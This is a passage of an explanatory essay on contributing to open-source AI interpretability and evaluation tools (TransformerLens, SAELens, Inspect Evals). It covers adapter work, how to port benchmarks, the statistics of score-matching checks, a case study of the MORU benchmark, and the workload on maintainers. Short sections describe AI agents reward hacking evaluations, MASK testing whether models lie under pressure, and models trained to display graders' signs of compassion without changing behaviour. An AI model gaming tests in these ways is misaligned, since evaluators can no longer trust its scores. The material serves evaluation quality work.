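The new design makes each model family easier to add, which should let more people contribute. It also makes the work easier to automate. In April 2026, Larson was building a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft adapters, and he hoped eventually to automate their creation completely.

By September 2026, the commit log included one pull request, number 1542, that added more than 25 adapters for model families ranging from GPT-1, OpenAI's original 2018 model, to Llama 4. Its commit messages list Claude Fable 5 as co-author. Any one of these adapters could have been a newcomer's first contribution, but none of them still needs to be written.

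The pull request also shows that much of the work goes beyond bookkeeping. A small test model for ByteDance's Seed-OSS exposed a fault in the shared code that left wrapped models partly in training mode, which made the output of some models vary randomly. Adding GLM-4.7-Flash revealed that the library read one position setting but never applied it, which also affected DeepSeek-V3. In a test of the FalconMamba adapter, deliberately removing a setting raised the error from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001. An outsider who could do that kind of checking would still be useful, but it requires far more knowledge than filling in a template. People with the hardware could also run the benchmark on large models, which still needs to be done.

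Contributors can also publish an adapter in a separate package, which TransformerLens finds once a user installs it, as TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* describes. The author doesn't have to wait for the project to review the code or put out a release, but users then depend on whatever tests the author chose to run.

### nnsight and SAELens

nnsight largely avoids the need for adapters. It wraps models written in PyTorch, the programming library that Transformers also uses, and by default keeps each model's own names. A user who wants the layers of GPT-2 asks for "transformer.h", and one who wants those of Llama asks for "model.layers". A new model therefore usually needs no code from a contributor, but researchers who compare several families have to adjust their own scripts for each. This design also leaves newcomers without a self-contained first task. Improvements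 to nnsight are more likely to involve the machinery that intercepts a running model, which takes longer to learn.

Contributors to SAELens typically work on sparse autoencoders rather than language models. Typical contributions include a new autoencoder design or a loader for autoencoders that another group has trained and released. Like the weight conversion above, a loader has to give someone else's matrices the right names and shapes. It also has to record which activations the autoencoder was trained on. An autoencoder trained on centred activations will get unfamiliar input from a model with raw weights, and may represent it poorly without raising an error.

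TransformerLens and SAELens overlap in code as well as people. TransformerLens 2.0 removed its tools for running models with sparse autoencoders attached, and the project directs users to SAELens for them. SAELens maintainers also contribute to TransformerLens as outsiders. An account that appears to belong to David Chanin reported that TransformerLens wouldn't import because a required package was missing, and Meyer opened a pull request to add it. Another account, apparently Curt Tigges's, proposed a tool for comparing logits.

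### Smaller jobs

Many outside contributions don't involve new models. According to its release notes, TransformerLens 2.5.0 included two such contributions from JasonGross, the account that had also filed many issues on Inspect. One fixed a typo in the bug report form and the other a wrong parameter name in the documentation. The account adamkarvonen proposed a demo that collects activations from a single point in a model.

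Bug fixes often start with someone's own experiment. The user degenfabian reported that Bloom models gave strange output when they reused stored results from earlier tokens, which is a standard way to speed up text generation. degenfabian then opened a pull request with a fix. Another user, yzhhr, fixed a conflict between the same feature and the mask that marks which tokens a model should ignore.

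New features can be just as small. In version 2.5.0, joelburget added an option to load only the first few layers of a model, which saves memory when studying the early ones. The next release, by hannamw and FlyingPumba, let users separate attention heads that share keys and values and examine each one individually.

Redesigns can undo such work. TransformerBridge launched without the option to load only the first few layers, and Larson asked anyone who relied on that option to open an issue. Small fixes also take more work while the old and new designs overlap. HookedTransformer will remain until the next major version, and a pull request that changes a feature found in both designs usually has to cover both. In June 2026, the full-model tests for HookedTransformer were switched off because of a fault in the test setup, so anyone changing the old code had to check much more by hand.

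Documentation remains the easiest place to find something to fix. In an older copy of Nanda's notebook, the text gives head 7 as the one to be disabled, but the code disables head 8. The text also reverses two axes of the attention weights, which the code prints correctly. The guides for writing adapters are inconsistent too. To make TransformerLens recognise a new adapter, a contributor has to list it in two files according to the specification, three according to the creation guide, and four according to the June 2026 contributing guide. If a contributor lists it in only two, the adapter loads, but the program that searches Hugging Face won't look for its models. The project has an automated test for this, which names the missing entry.

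## What does it take to port an evaluation into Inspect?

Outsiders who preferred testing models to looking inside them could port a published benchmark into Inspect Evals. This is similar to adding a model to TransformerLens, because the contributor rebuilds something that already exists and then shows that the two versions give the same results. But while two copies of a model should agree to about four decimal places, two correct versions of a benchmark can differ by several percentage points through chance alone.

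Inspect Evals accepted ports as pull requests until 8 May 2026. On that date, according to its *About the Register*, it switched to listing evaluations that their authors host themselves. Before the switch, contributors had to follow a quality assurance process that the maintainers came to call lengthy.

### Choosing a benchmark and planning the port

The maintainers kept a roadmap of benchmarks they wanted. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) explains that the maintainers gave each candidate a difficulty score and noted which capabilities it covered, so they could favour neglected areas. They posted the benchmarks they most wanted as GitHub issues, which anyone could work on.

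The Inspect Evals maintainers preferred benchmarks that came from a major lab or a credible academic group, were still hard for frontier models, and involved tools or several steps. They also wanted a published result for at least one frontier model so they could check the port against it. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* required a strong strategic reason for accepting a benchmark without such a result. The maintainers generally turned down benchmarks that one person had designed and nobody else had published or adopted.

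Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* advised newcomers to start with a question-and-answer benchmark before trying an agent benchmark. It also suggested looking for an existing implementation of the benchmark in another framework, such as EleutherAI's harness, and adapting that code with credit.

Before writing any code, the contributor was supposed to answer a long list of questions about the benchmark. Some were legal or ethical, such as what the dataset's licence allows and how somebody might misuse the evaluation. Others affected the score directly. A contributor who uses the validation set when the paper used the test set won't get the paper's result. It also helps to know what a model would score by guessing. Guessing scores 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, so if a strong model gets 27%, the port probably has a fault.

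The maintainers recommended keeping a log of decisions, with the reason for each and its likely effect on the results. They also encouraged contributors to open an issue describing the plan and any unresolved questions, so that someone could correct a misreading of the paper before it led to weeks of wasted work.

### Dataset, solver and scorer

The contributor then wrote the three parts of an Inspect evaluation. For the dataset, they converted each record into a sample and compared the number of samples with the number in the paper. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends loading one exact revision of the data, identified by a code that changes whenever the data does. Otherwise, the dataset's owner could correct a few answers and change everyone's scores, even if the port stayed the same.

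The solver had to give the model the same prompt and tools as the original evaluation. The maintainers wanted contributors to use Inspect's ready-made parts wherever possible, because custom code adds to the testing. Turn limits for agents needed particular care, because some models announce a plan in one turn and call the tool in the next, while others do both in one turn. A limit that suits one model can therefore cut another off before it finishes. The maintainers advised contributors to let a capable model attempt the task and see how many turns it took.

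Many scorers only compare text, and even those can go wrong. If the right answer is "B" and the model replies "B" followed by a line break, a scorer that requires an exact match will mark it wrong. When a second model judges the answers, it may apply different criteria than a human expert would. The maintainers suggested collecting 50 to 100 human ratings, or ratings from a stronger judge, and checking the judge against them. Error bars don't reveal this kind of mistake, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

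They also told contributors to let most errors stop the run. Code that catches an error and continues may record a failure that the model didn't cause.

### Tests, a first run and the logs

Unit tests check small pieces of code separately. They can use a mock model that returns fixed replies, so they cost nothing to run and give the same result each time. A gold solver is another useful check. It replaces the model and always submits the known right answer, so a score below 100% means the fault is in the scorer or the data.

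Inspect Evals followed a standard that AISI had written for its own private collection. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, requires unit tests for any custom tool or scorer, and tests to check that any outside data still loads. It also requires a log showing that a person or a frontier model completed at least one sample, and one in each category if there are several. The log is needed to tell an impossible task from a very hard one, since both produce a score of zero. Jay Bailey, a co-author, later became technical lead of Inspect Evals.

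Next came a first complete run, on perhaps five samples with a cheap model, to check that loading, prompting and scoring worked together. After larger runs, somebody had to read the logs. By March 2026 the project had a partly automated way to do this, which Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for coding agents, sets out. It uses a tool called Inspect Scout to search the records for four problems:

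- The agent failed because of something external, such as a network fault or missing software.
- It had the right answer but put it in the wrong format.
- It succeeded by reward hacking, which means getting the score in a way the test's author didn't intend.
- It refused on ethical grounds.

The first two make a model look less capable than it is, and reward hacking makes it look more capable. Contributors could add their own searches for a particular benchmark. The maintainers warned that the automated method was faster than reading by hand but could miss subtler problems.

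### The report and the review

The evaluation report contained the results the contributor wanted others to trust. Under the March 2026 rules, it had to cover three models from at least two companies, preferably models the original paper had tested. The contributor ran the whole dataset or spent $5 per model, whichever was cheaper, and all three models had to answer the same number of questions.

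The number of samples $5 covers depends on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the recommended models, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A question that uses 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 1.65 cents, so $5 covers about 300 such questions. An agent task that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $1.80 at full price, so $5 covers two. The rules set a minimum of 20 samples, and contributors who couldn't afford that many could ask the maintainers for help.

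The April 2026 version of Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required three more documents: a summary of a code review, a report on whether the evaluation's name matched what it measured, and an analysis of each model's logs. Contributors could write these themselves, but the maintainers said that was a lot of work and recommended using a coding agent and spot-checking its output.

After an automated review, a maintainer read the code, usually within a few days, and asked for changes. Once satisfied, the maintainer merged the port. Contributors could use AI to write code, but a person had to review and test it before submission, and contributors had to reply to human reviewers themselves.

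### Arcadia Impact's volunteer cohorts

Some volunteers went through this process in five-week cohorts that Arcadia Impact organised, each with one technical project manager for five to ten engineers. Abbas and colleagues explain that after a week of introduction, each contributor wrote a Benchmark Development Plan covering the evaluation's scope, method, scoring and checks, which the project manager and another volunteer reviewed. The volunteers then wrote the code as a draft pull request, went through another round of review, and submitted the final version with an evaluation report.

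They worked in pairs, and each ran the other's port on part of the data. This takes little effort and catches certain errors. Someone who has just installed the software will notice a missing dependency that the port's author would miss because their computer already has it. Partners are less likely to notice a misreading of the paper unless they read it too.

Abbas and colleagues concluded that cohorts increased contributions effectively while maintaining quality. However, they ran the programme themselves, and they did not publish a completion rate, the number of cohorts, how many people started, or how many of the resulting pull requests the project merged. The autumn 2025 funding proposal from the predecessor of Generality Labs gives no completion rate either. A cohort would add five to ten evaluations if every volunteer ported one benchmark, but nothing published shows how close any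 cohort came to that. The collection had grown to more than 70 evaluations by mid-2025, including some written by contractors and unaffiliated contributors.

### How good is the ±5% test?

Before accepting a port, the maintainers ran frontier models on part of it and checked that the results were within ±5% of the reference implementation's. A larger difference had to be investigated but didn't automatically rule out the port. Contributors were supposed to use the whole dataset if they could, or a random subset if that cost too much, with a maximum of $100 or 10–20% of the data.

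Both rules sound reasonable, but they conflict when the subset is small. Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 62% and the published figure is exactly right. Read ±5% as percentage points, so that a port passes if it scores between 57% and 67%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the true one. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

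√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. With 100 questions, that gives √(0.62 × 0.38/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points. The edge of the band is only about one standard error away, and a normally distributed result falls further out than that about 30% of the time. (Counting whole questions brings the figure down to about 26%, if a score of exactly 57% or 67% passes.) So nearly a third of correct ports would fail.

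The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes. The last column is for a faulty port that lowers the same model's true score by ten points, to 52%.

| Questions | Standard error | Correct port fails | Faulty port passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.9 points | 65% | 24% |
| 55 | 6.5 points | 44% | 22% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 30% | 16% |
| 200 | 3.4 points | 15% | 8% |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 4% | 2% |

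The test works well with 400 questions and badly with 20, the minimum for an evaluation report in 2026. A contributor with $100 could run 55 of the $1.80 agent tasks. The limit of 10–20% also allows far more questions on some benchmarks than on others. Ten percent of MATH's 5,000 questions is 500, which is plenty. HumanEval, a test of writing Python code, has 164 questions, so even 20% is only 33. With 33 questions, a correct port would fail the test more than half the time.

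Adding questions does not make the test sensitive to small faults. If a bug lowers the port's true score by exactly five points, the port passes about half the time with either 100 or 400 questions, because its true score is at the edge of the passing range.

Abbas and colleagues don't define the 5%. If they meant 5% of the published score, the band would extend only 3.1 points on each side of 62%, and a correct port tested on 100 questions would fail 52% of the time.

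After a false alarm, the contributor wastes time looking for a bug that isn't there. The greater danger is that they will draw another random subset and try again. With three independent attempts on 100 questions each, a correct port will almost certainly pass at least once, but the port that scores ten points too low also has about a 40% chance of doing so. The test is only meaningful if contributors report every attempt.

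It is better to report the difference with its uncertainty, as the later report format in Inspect Evals' *Make an Evaluation Report* does. Its made-up example has a score of 60% on 100 samples, a reference score of 58% and a standard error of 4.9 points. The standard error shows that the two-point difference is well within chance, and that a run of this size couldn't have detected a real difference of two points.

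### What repeated runs can fix

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Inspect can run each question several times and average the results, which reduces some of the noise.

Miller attributes the variance of a score partly to random variation in the model's answers to a given question and partly to the choice of questions, because some random subsets are easier than others. If the contributor asks each question K times, the variance from the answers shrinks to 1/K, while the variance from the choice of questions stays the same.

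In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the benchmark. The choice of questions then accounts for a third of the variance, and randomness in the answers accounts for the rest. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points if the model answers each once, 4.1 if it answers twice and 3.5 if it answers four times. More repeats can't reduce it below 2.9, and even then a correct port fails the ±5-point test about 8% of the time. Asking 400 different questions once takes as many answers as asking 100 questions four times, but reduces the standard error to 2.5. A contributor with money for 400 answers should therefore use all the available questions before repeating any.

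Abbas and colleagues used Miller's result to decide how many repeats were worth running. They ran 100 questions ten times each and measured both parts of the variance. Once the part from random answers, divided by the number of repeats K, was much smaller than the other part, more repeats would add little precision.

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent. Treating 400 answers to 100 questions as 400 independent results would give a standard error of 2.5 points when the true one is 3.5. Related questions cause the same problem, as in MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but the correct figure, allowing for the translations, was 1.62.

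Repeated runs are more useful when the port and the reference cover exactly the same questions. If the contributor's score and the published score both come from the full dataset, neither can benefit from an easier selection of questions, and the only random variation left is in the model's answers. The same is true if the contributor can run the original code on the same subset as the port. Repeating both versions then reduces that variation as far as the budget allows. Comparing the results question by question may also show where the two versions disagree, which an overall score can't.

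Running an evaluation more times doesn't fix an error in the port. If the ported prompt omits an instruction that the original included, every run omits it, so averaging makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the error.

### Why ports fail to match

Some ports produce scores that differ from the original results by more than chance can explain. Abbas and colleagues found that this was fairly common, often because the exact settings of the original evaluation were unpublished. These settings include the model version and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

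A difference in temperature alone can make a port score differently from the original. Miller considers a true/false test on which the model's chance of giving the right answer ranges evenly from one third to 100%. At the normal temperature, the model scores 67% on average. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, which is right whenever that chance was above a half, so it scores 75%. Contributors shouldn't set the temperature to zero just to get steadier results, because that changes what they are measuring and can also increase the part of the variance that repeats don't reduce.

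A paper may describe its prompt in a sentence and leave out the worked examples or the exact instructions for formatting an answer. The contributor can sometimes find these in the original code, if the authors released it. Otherwise the contributor has to guess, and should record the guess in the report.

The original code can be wrong too. Abbas and colleagues list buggy reference implementations among the obstacles that no single organisation can overcome alone. A contributor who finds a bug can copy it, which makes the scores match but preserves a faulty measurement, or fix it and get a better test that no longer agrees with the paper. Users need to know about the bug either way. The maintainers asked contributors to list any departures from the paper beside the results, so a contributor who corrected a bug could explain there why the scores didn't match.

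Tools cause trouble mainly in agent evaluations. If a command in the sandbox fails without a clear error message, the agent may try it several times and give up, and the log records a wrong answer. In feedback that Arcadia collected from AISI and its US counterpart in September 2025, users complained of badly configured tools and unnoticed reward hacking. Some were repeating the quality checks themselves because they didn't trust the ports.

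A port that matches when it is merged can also stop matching later. According to the proposal from the predecessor of Generality Labs, some evaluations stopped working entirely when a Hugging Face package moved to version 4.0.0. Other dependency changes altered how an evaluation behaved without anyone noticing. Pinning versions protects a single evaluation, but two evaluations in one package may need different versions of the same dependency.

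These faults can occur together and partly cancel out. A scorer that is too lenient may offset a tool that sometimes fails, leaving the total score about right. A matching score is therefore good evidence that the port is correct only if someone has also read the logs.

### MORU Bench

In February 2026, a former iOS engineer looking for a new career contacted CaML through an incubator for projects on AI and animals. CaML develops ways to measure and increase models' compassion towards animals and other non-human beings. It asked him to port one of its benchmarks, MORU (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty), to Inspect. He had worked in Swift, whereas Inspect uses Python, and he had never done a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Bailey reviewed his pull request, and the engineer finished the project within three weeks.

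The announcement, *MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion*, explains that CaML wanted to find out whether training a model on material that favours animals makes it more compassionate in general, or only towards beings like those in the training data. MORU therefore covers other cases: organisms in an ocean on Jupiter's moon Europa, digital minds and vulnerable people. In one scenario, a geologist wants to drill faster, which would probably kill any organisms nearby.

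The dataset has 67 questions, each in English, Malay and Hindi, for 201 in total. Most of the complexity is in the scorer, which uses other models to grade each reply on up to 16 dimensions, such as whether it considers the organisms' welfare and whether it offers a less harmful alternative. Each grader gives a 1 or a 0 on every dimension that applies. If three apply, and one grader gives 1, 1 and 0 while another gives 1, 0 and 0, the averages for the three dimensions are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reply's score is 0.5.

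The report in Inspect Evals' *MORU* covers five models from four companies, and each model answered every question three times. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 84.2% and Grok 4.1 Fast lowest at 71.1%. The report doesn't compare these scores with published results because CaML's paper was still unfinished, so the ±5% test, the main check on most ports, could not be used. The announcement has very similar scores, including 84.4% for GPT-5.2, but they come from the benchmark's own developers and aren't an independent check.

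The report also shows how hard some of the other advice is to follow. It gives no standard errors, and because every question appears in three languages, the 603 answers per model contain much less information than 603 independent answers would. The gap between Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (71.3%) is not meaningful. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also one of the two graders, so it helped grade its own answers. The scores come from the first version of the dataset, and a later version corrected problems in four of the Malay and Hindi question numbers. The documentation also has small errors. It lists 34 Europa questions, but its breakdown by type adds up to 32, and the notes for coding agents in Inspect Evals' *MORU (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty)* give 17 dimensions, while the main page gives 16.

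None of this suggests that the engineer did the job badly. He pinned the data, published the commands he had used, and tested more models than the March rules would have required. He thought the work was closer to his old job than anything else he had tried while changing careers, because it meant building to a specification and making sure the tests covered it. He suspected that writing an evaluation was one of the easier tasks, and that maintaining a framework would be more interesting. His example is encouraging for software engineers with no background in AI research, but he had professional experience, a coding agent and a benchmark whose developers wanted it ported. A student working alone from an old paper would find it harder.

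### Do benchmarks help the wrong side?

He was less sure whether the work did any good. AI companies use benchmarks as targets, he reasoned, so a benchmark for compassion might make models more compassionate. But during a stay at the EA Hotel, a residence popular with people in effective altruism, he had met several AI safety people who thought that most evaluations advance capabilities instead of safety. A company can use a test of advanced mathematics to find where its model is weak and check whether the latest change helped, so whoever writes the test does some of the company's development work for free. He said he didn't have enough experience to hold a strong view.

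Bailey replied that the critics had a point. He suggested that before releasing an evaluation, people should ask whether they would be happy for frontier companies to train on it or try to raise their scores on it. The answer might be no for advanced mathematics, and the author would then have to decide whether knowing more about models' abilities was worth the help to developers. But someone who writes an evaluation of moral reasoning under uncertainty might want companies to try to raise their scores.

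This is a sensible rule for new benchmarks, and it supports the decision to release MORU. It is harder to apply to the rest of Inspect Evals, because the maintainers preferred difficult tests with tools and several steps, and a company would also find these most useful for improving its agents. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that people could use the same infrastructure to make models better at harmful tasks, and said they reduced the risk by concentrating on safety-relevant evaluations and working with safety organisations. But a port usually starts from an already public benchmark, so it makes an existing target easier to use rather than creating a new one. Large companies can write their own version in a few days, and probably gain less from a port than a small safety group.

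Bailey's rule also leaves a problem for benchmarks like MORU. MORU's graders look for visible signs, such as whether a reply acknowledges uncertainty or mentions the organisms' welfare. A company that trained on the questions could teach a model to include these signs without changing how it behaves when it controls the drill. The score would rise, but CaML could no longer tell from it whether the model had become more compassionate.

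## How much work does a contribution make for the maintainers?

Jay Bailey had to review MORU before it could join Inspect Evals. That work ended when the port was ready to merge. Maintenance continues, because somebody has to fix MORU's bugs, answer questions about it and keep it running as the software around it changes. Contributors take part in the review, so they know roughly how much work it is, but they may never see the upkeep, which can go on for years after they have left.

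### Before the merge

The work can begin before a contributor writes any code. People ask whether the project wants a change, how to install the development version, or why a test fails on their computer. Ali endorsed the grant application on the TransformerLens funding page and mentioned that Meyer volunteered to answer community questions on Slack.

Abbas and colleagues describe how reviewers of ports for Inspect Evals, besides reading the code, ran each benchmark by hand to confirm that it worked from start to finish and then read the logs. Reviewers who find a small fault can explain it and wait for a new version, or fix it themselves. The Inspect Evals maintainers ask contributors to leave their pull requests open to edits and warn them that reviewers may commit small corrections directly. This is often quicker for the reviewer, since explaining a one-line fix can take longer than making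 it, but the contributor learns less and the maintainer does part of the contributor's job.

The maintainers of Inspect Evals have tried to move some of this work to contributors. Someone who fixes a bug is supposed to write tests for any complicated change, run the evaluation on a few samples, read the transcripts if they are relevant, and decide whether the fix could alter anyone's results. An automated reviewer then comments on the code. For new evaluations, the maintainers also wanted the code review, validity report and log analysis. These save time only if the maintainers can trust them. A maintainer who doubts a contributor's log analysis has to open the logs and redo much of it.

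TransformerLens went through a similar change. In 2024, Meyer wanted every new model to come with figures showing that its logits matched Hugging Face's. He thought this was too much to ask of contributors without help, so he planned a tool to produce the figures for them. He also hoped to store the figures and recalculate them from time to time, to check whether later changes to the library had altered a model's output. By version 3.0, as Larson explained, everyone who added an adapter had to run it through a verification suite as part of the pull request. The suite took work to build, but it then saved reviewers some checking on every new adapter.

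### After the merge

Fixing a scorer that marks some right answers wrong may take one line of code, but scores from before and after the fix are not comparable. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* therefore requires a new version number and a changelog entry. Each version has a number, which goes up when results may have changed, and a letter, which advances when users may have to change their commands. The example given is MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs when pressed to lie. It is at version 2-A, so its results have stopped being comparable once and its commands have stayed the same. Even adding an optional setting requires a new letter, because anyone who tried to use the setting with an older version would get an error.

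Somebody then has to check that the corrected evaluation still works. Abbas and colleagues repeated their manual tests whenever someone updated an implementation, and they called the overhead substantial but didn't say how many hours it took. Under the March 2026 rules, the computing for a new report on three models would have cost at most about $15. Most of the burden is the time someone spends reading the logs.

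Automated tests also need maintenance. By March 2026, the Inspect Evals team had written instructions for coding agents to do some of it. In one workflow, an agent receives a link to a failed test run, finds the fault, writes a fix and opens a pull request. In another, an agent labels every test that takes more than ten seconds, because an unlabelled slow test can make the whole set of checks fail. A person still had to start each workflow. TransformerLens seems to have had no such help in February 2025. Four of the seven newest entries in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* were pull requests in which Meyer appears to have been repairing the test system, all opened within about two days of each other.

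The amount of one-off work depends on how many contributions arrive, while the amount of upkeep depends on how many the project has already accepted. As an illustration, if each evaluation needed half an hour of upkeep a month, the 90 evaluations that Inspect Evals had in September 2025 would take 45 hours a month. The 120 that its maintainers counted by May 2026 would take 60, even if nobody submitted anything new. The real average is unknown, and upkeep surely varies a lot between evaluations, since far less can go wrong with a multiple-choice test than with an agent task that has its own sandbox.

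Removing features can reduce upkeep, but it creates work for users. TransformerLens 3.0 renamed many of the points where researchers read activations. Larson kept the old names working so that existing notebooks would run, and intends to keep them throughout version 3. He warned that they "have a real maintenance cost" and might be removed in version 4.

### When somebody else's software changes

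A contribution can need upkeep even if it contains no mistakes. Many evaluations load their questions through `datasets`, a package from Hugging Face. Some of the data used to come with a loading script, a small program that the package ran to read the files. Version 4.0.0 stopped running these scripts, so data that depended on one would no longer load.

GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that UK AISI lists among the agent evaluations in Inspect Evals, shows what the repair involved. After Datasets 4.0.0 was released, NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA's data was unusable because it relied on a script. The reply was that there had been no time to change it and a pull request would be welcome. Another user then converted the data to Parquet, a standard format for tables. GAIA's questions have PDFs, images, spreadsheets and other kinds of files attached. The user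 knew of no column type that could load such a mixture automatically, so they suggested keeping a column of file locations so that people could still fetch the originals.

Arcadia Impact didn't name the evaluations that version 4.0.0 broke, so GAIA may not have been one of those its team had to repair, but the steps would have been much the same for any of them. A maintainer has to work out why the data won't load, then either wait for its owner to fix it or find a converted copy. After that, they have to point the evaluation at the new copy, check that no questions are missing, and run it again. If the original contributor has moved on, someone who may never have read the paper has to do all of this.

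Staying on an old version of a package postpones the work, but it can also make jobs fail. METR pins the version of Inspect that its evaluation platform uses. When a task needs a newer version, the job fails during installation until someone updates the pinned version or the user overrides it. METR's engineers treat a run of these failures as the signal to update.

Inspect's developers face the same problem with the companies whose models and tools it connects to. UK AISI's changelog lists a fix for a failure that occurred when an agent's tools changed during a run with a Claude model Inspect didn't recognise. Another fix dealt with how version 28 of Docker Engine, the software that runs many sandboxes, handles unknown users. A framework would need fixes like these even if it stopped accepting contributions.

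TransformerLens has passed some of this work to Hugging Face. Version 3.0 runs Hugging Face's code, so Hugging Face's engineers and contributors now maintain the code that does most of the calculation. Hugging Face says its library has more than 400 models and a million lines of Python. It estimates that letting models share code cut the work of maintaining them by a factor of about 15. A large saving is plausible, because correcting one shared file should take less work than correcting dozens of copies.

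### How many hours did Inspect Evals need?

The best figures for total workload come from the funding proposal that Arcadia wrote for Inspect Evals in autumn 2025. Users and contributors had complained that replies were slow, so the team had set targets:

- A pull request would get a first response within three days.
- Each later response would come within 24 hours.
- A bug report would get a response within three days, which usually meant a fix as well.

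Arcadia estimated from its past data that it needed at least 68 hours of software engineering to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The 68-hour estimate didn't allow for growth in the number of pull requests and bug reports, or for urgent requests from prominent users, which sometimes needed attention within about a day.

Arcadia didn't state the period that these hours cover, but it was probably a week. The team had asked for 3.0 full-time posts and was left with 1.2, which at 37.5 hours a week come to exactly 45 hours. The proposal's four part-time engineers were to work between 49 and 73 hours a week in total, which also fits.

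These estimates come from an organisation that was asking for money, and they are hard to reconcile with its budget. Arcadia expected £53,000 from its contract with AISI for September to November. It said that another $50,000 would bring the total to £90,000 and pay for about 3.0 posts, or £30,000 per post over the three months. At that rate, £53,000 pays for nearly 1.8 posts, or about 1.5 if 20% VAT still had to come out of it. Either way, the 45 hours may be somewhat low. Management costs that don't shrink with the team could explain part of the difference.

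Donors on Manifund gave the $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn contributed $10,000 and Nanda the last $20,000, and both thought a larger funder should take over. The shortage described in the proposal was therefore a prediction of what would happen without the money, and nobody measured an actual backlog.

### From a shortfall to a backlog

If a pull request takes a maintainer 4 hours in total, a round number chosen for illustration and not taken from Arcadia, the 23-hour shortage would have left about six pull requests unreviewed in each period. If the period is a week, about 75 would have been waiting after the 13 weeks from September to November.

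This probably overstates the backlog, because it assumes that 68 hours of work arrived every week, but that is how many hours Arcadia needed to reply on time. A team with a three-day target needs some slack, since pull requests come in bunches and a reviewer who is always busy can't start on a new one.

The simplest textbook model of a queue gives a rough idea of how much slack. It has jobs that arrive at random, take varying amounts of time, and go through one at a time in order. If an average of λ jobs arrive each week and the team can handle μ, the share finished within t weeks is

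1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t).

If each pull request takes 4 hours, a team with 68 hours a week can handle 17 a week, and one with 45 hours can handle 11.25. The table shows how each team would do with different workloads.

| Work arriving per week | Finished within 3 days, 68-hour team | Finished within 3 days, 45-hour team |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 97% | 62% |
| 40 hours | 95% | 41% |
| 44 hours | 92% | 10% |
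| 53 hours | 80% | Backlog grows by two pull requests a week |

In this model, a team that needs 68 hours a week to meet a three-day target 80% of the time has about 53 hours of actual work. With 45 hours available, it falls behind by 8 hours, or two pull requests, each week. By the end of November it would be about 26 pull requests behind, roughly a third of the first estimate. The exact figures are unreliable because the model leaves out the 24-hour target for follow-ups and treats bug reports as pull requests.

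The rows above the last one are perhaps more useful to a contributor. With 44 hours of work and 45 hours of capacity, the team would eventually finish everything but would miss the three-day target nine times out of ten. A project that appears fully staffed can therefore keep contributors waiting for weeks.

A real backlog wouldn't grow in a straight line, because people would respond to it. Some contributors would give up, and maintainers might review less thoroughly or put off work that has no deadline. Arcadia had already put off such work, saying that limited capacity prevented it from improving evaluations before users ran into problems. Putting off this work saves time at first, but users later report the bugs it would have prevented.

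### What users complained about

In September 2025, Arcadia collected feedback from six staff at AISI and two at CAISI, AISI's US counterpart. This is a small sample, but these organisations had the most demanding uses for the collection. In June of that year, Arcadia's team had also interviewed more than a dozen people who work on evaluations.

Some evaluations crashed because of errors in the port, while others failed silently and still produced a normal-looking score. Silent failures are more serious than crashes because the wrong score can end up in somebody's results. The benchmarks' own data also had faults, which a faithful port would reproduce.

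Users also couldn't change some settings without editing the source code. Someone who wanted a different scorer or sandbox often had to modify their own copy of the evaluation. That may solve the immediate problem, but the user then has to merge every later fix into the modified copy or go without it. Others who wanted to run hundreds of instances at once had trouble coordinating them and handling errors. Some asked for simpler agent tasks that didn't need a sandbox.

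Many of these complaints were about things that someone porting a benchmark had little reason to consider. A person who rebuilds a benchmark from a paper is finished when the scores match. A government team testing a model before its release needs to swap parts, run the evaluation on a large scale, and know that a low score isn't caused by a broken tool. Arcadia made a similar point about the people who created the benchmarks, who hadn't written them for such testing and had little incentive to do the engineering it requires. The remaining work goes to the maintainers as user requests after the review.

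### What contributors said about reviews

Contributors quoted in the same proposal were happy with the response times. Jay Chooi, a member of a student AI safety group at Harvard, usually got a review within 24 hours and found that maintainers followed up until they merged the work. Duong reported that maintainers reviewed five of six pull requests within three business days and tested the changes themselves. Pranshu, the Cloudera engineer, also found them prompt.

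Arcadia asked for these statements to support its funding request. It included every statement it received, so it didn't leave out unfavorable ones, but people who had waited a month for a reply were less likely to be asked or to answer. The praise is consistent with the complaints about slow replies, because those complaints led the team to adopt its targets and the contributors may have submitted their work after that. Duong's five out of six is 83%, just above Arcadia's 80% target, but six pull requests from one person are too few to show whether the team usually met it.

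The fast reviews took hours that the team could have spent on something else. Testing a contributor's changes and following up until the work is finished makes a project pleasant to contribute to, but it takes a lot of the maintainers' time. The volunteer cohorts needed even more attention, since each had its own project manager.

In the partial sample from Ecosyste.ms, TransformerLens pull requests took an average of 16 days to close and issues about two months. Issues drew an average of 4.4 comments each, compared with 1.5 for pull requests, so much of the discussion was on issues rather than on submitted code. These figures don't measure effort, since a pull request can wait two weeks and then take ten minutes to review. They do suggest that bug reports and questions are a large part of the work and wait longer than pull requests. Similarly, Meyer dealt with every waiting pull request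 in his first month as maintainer, but the issue tracker was still full at the end.

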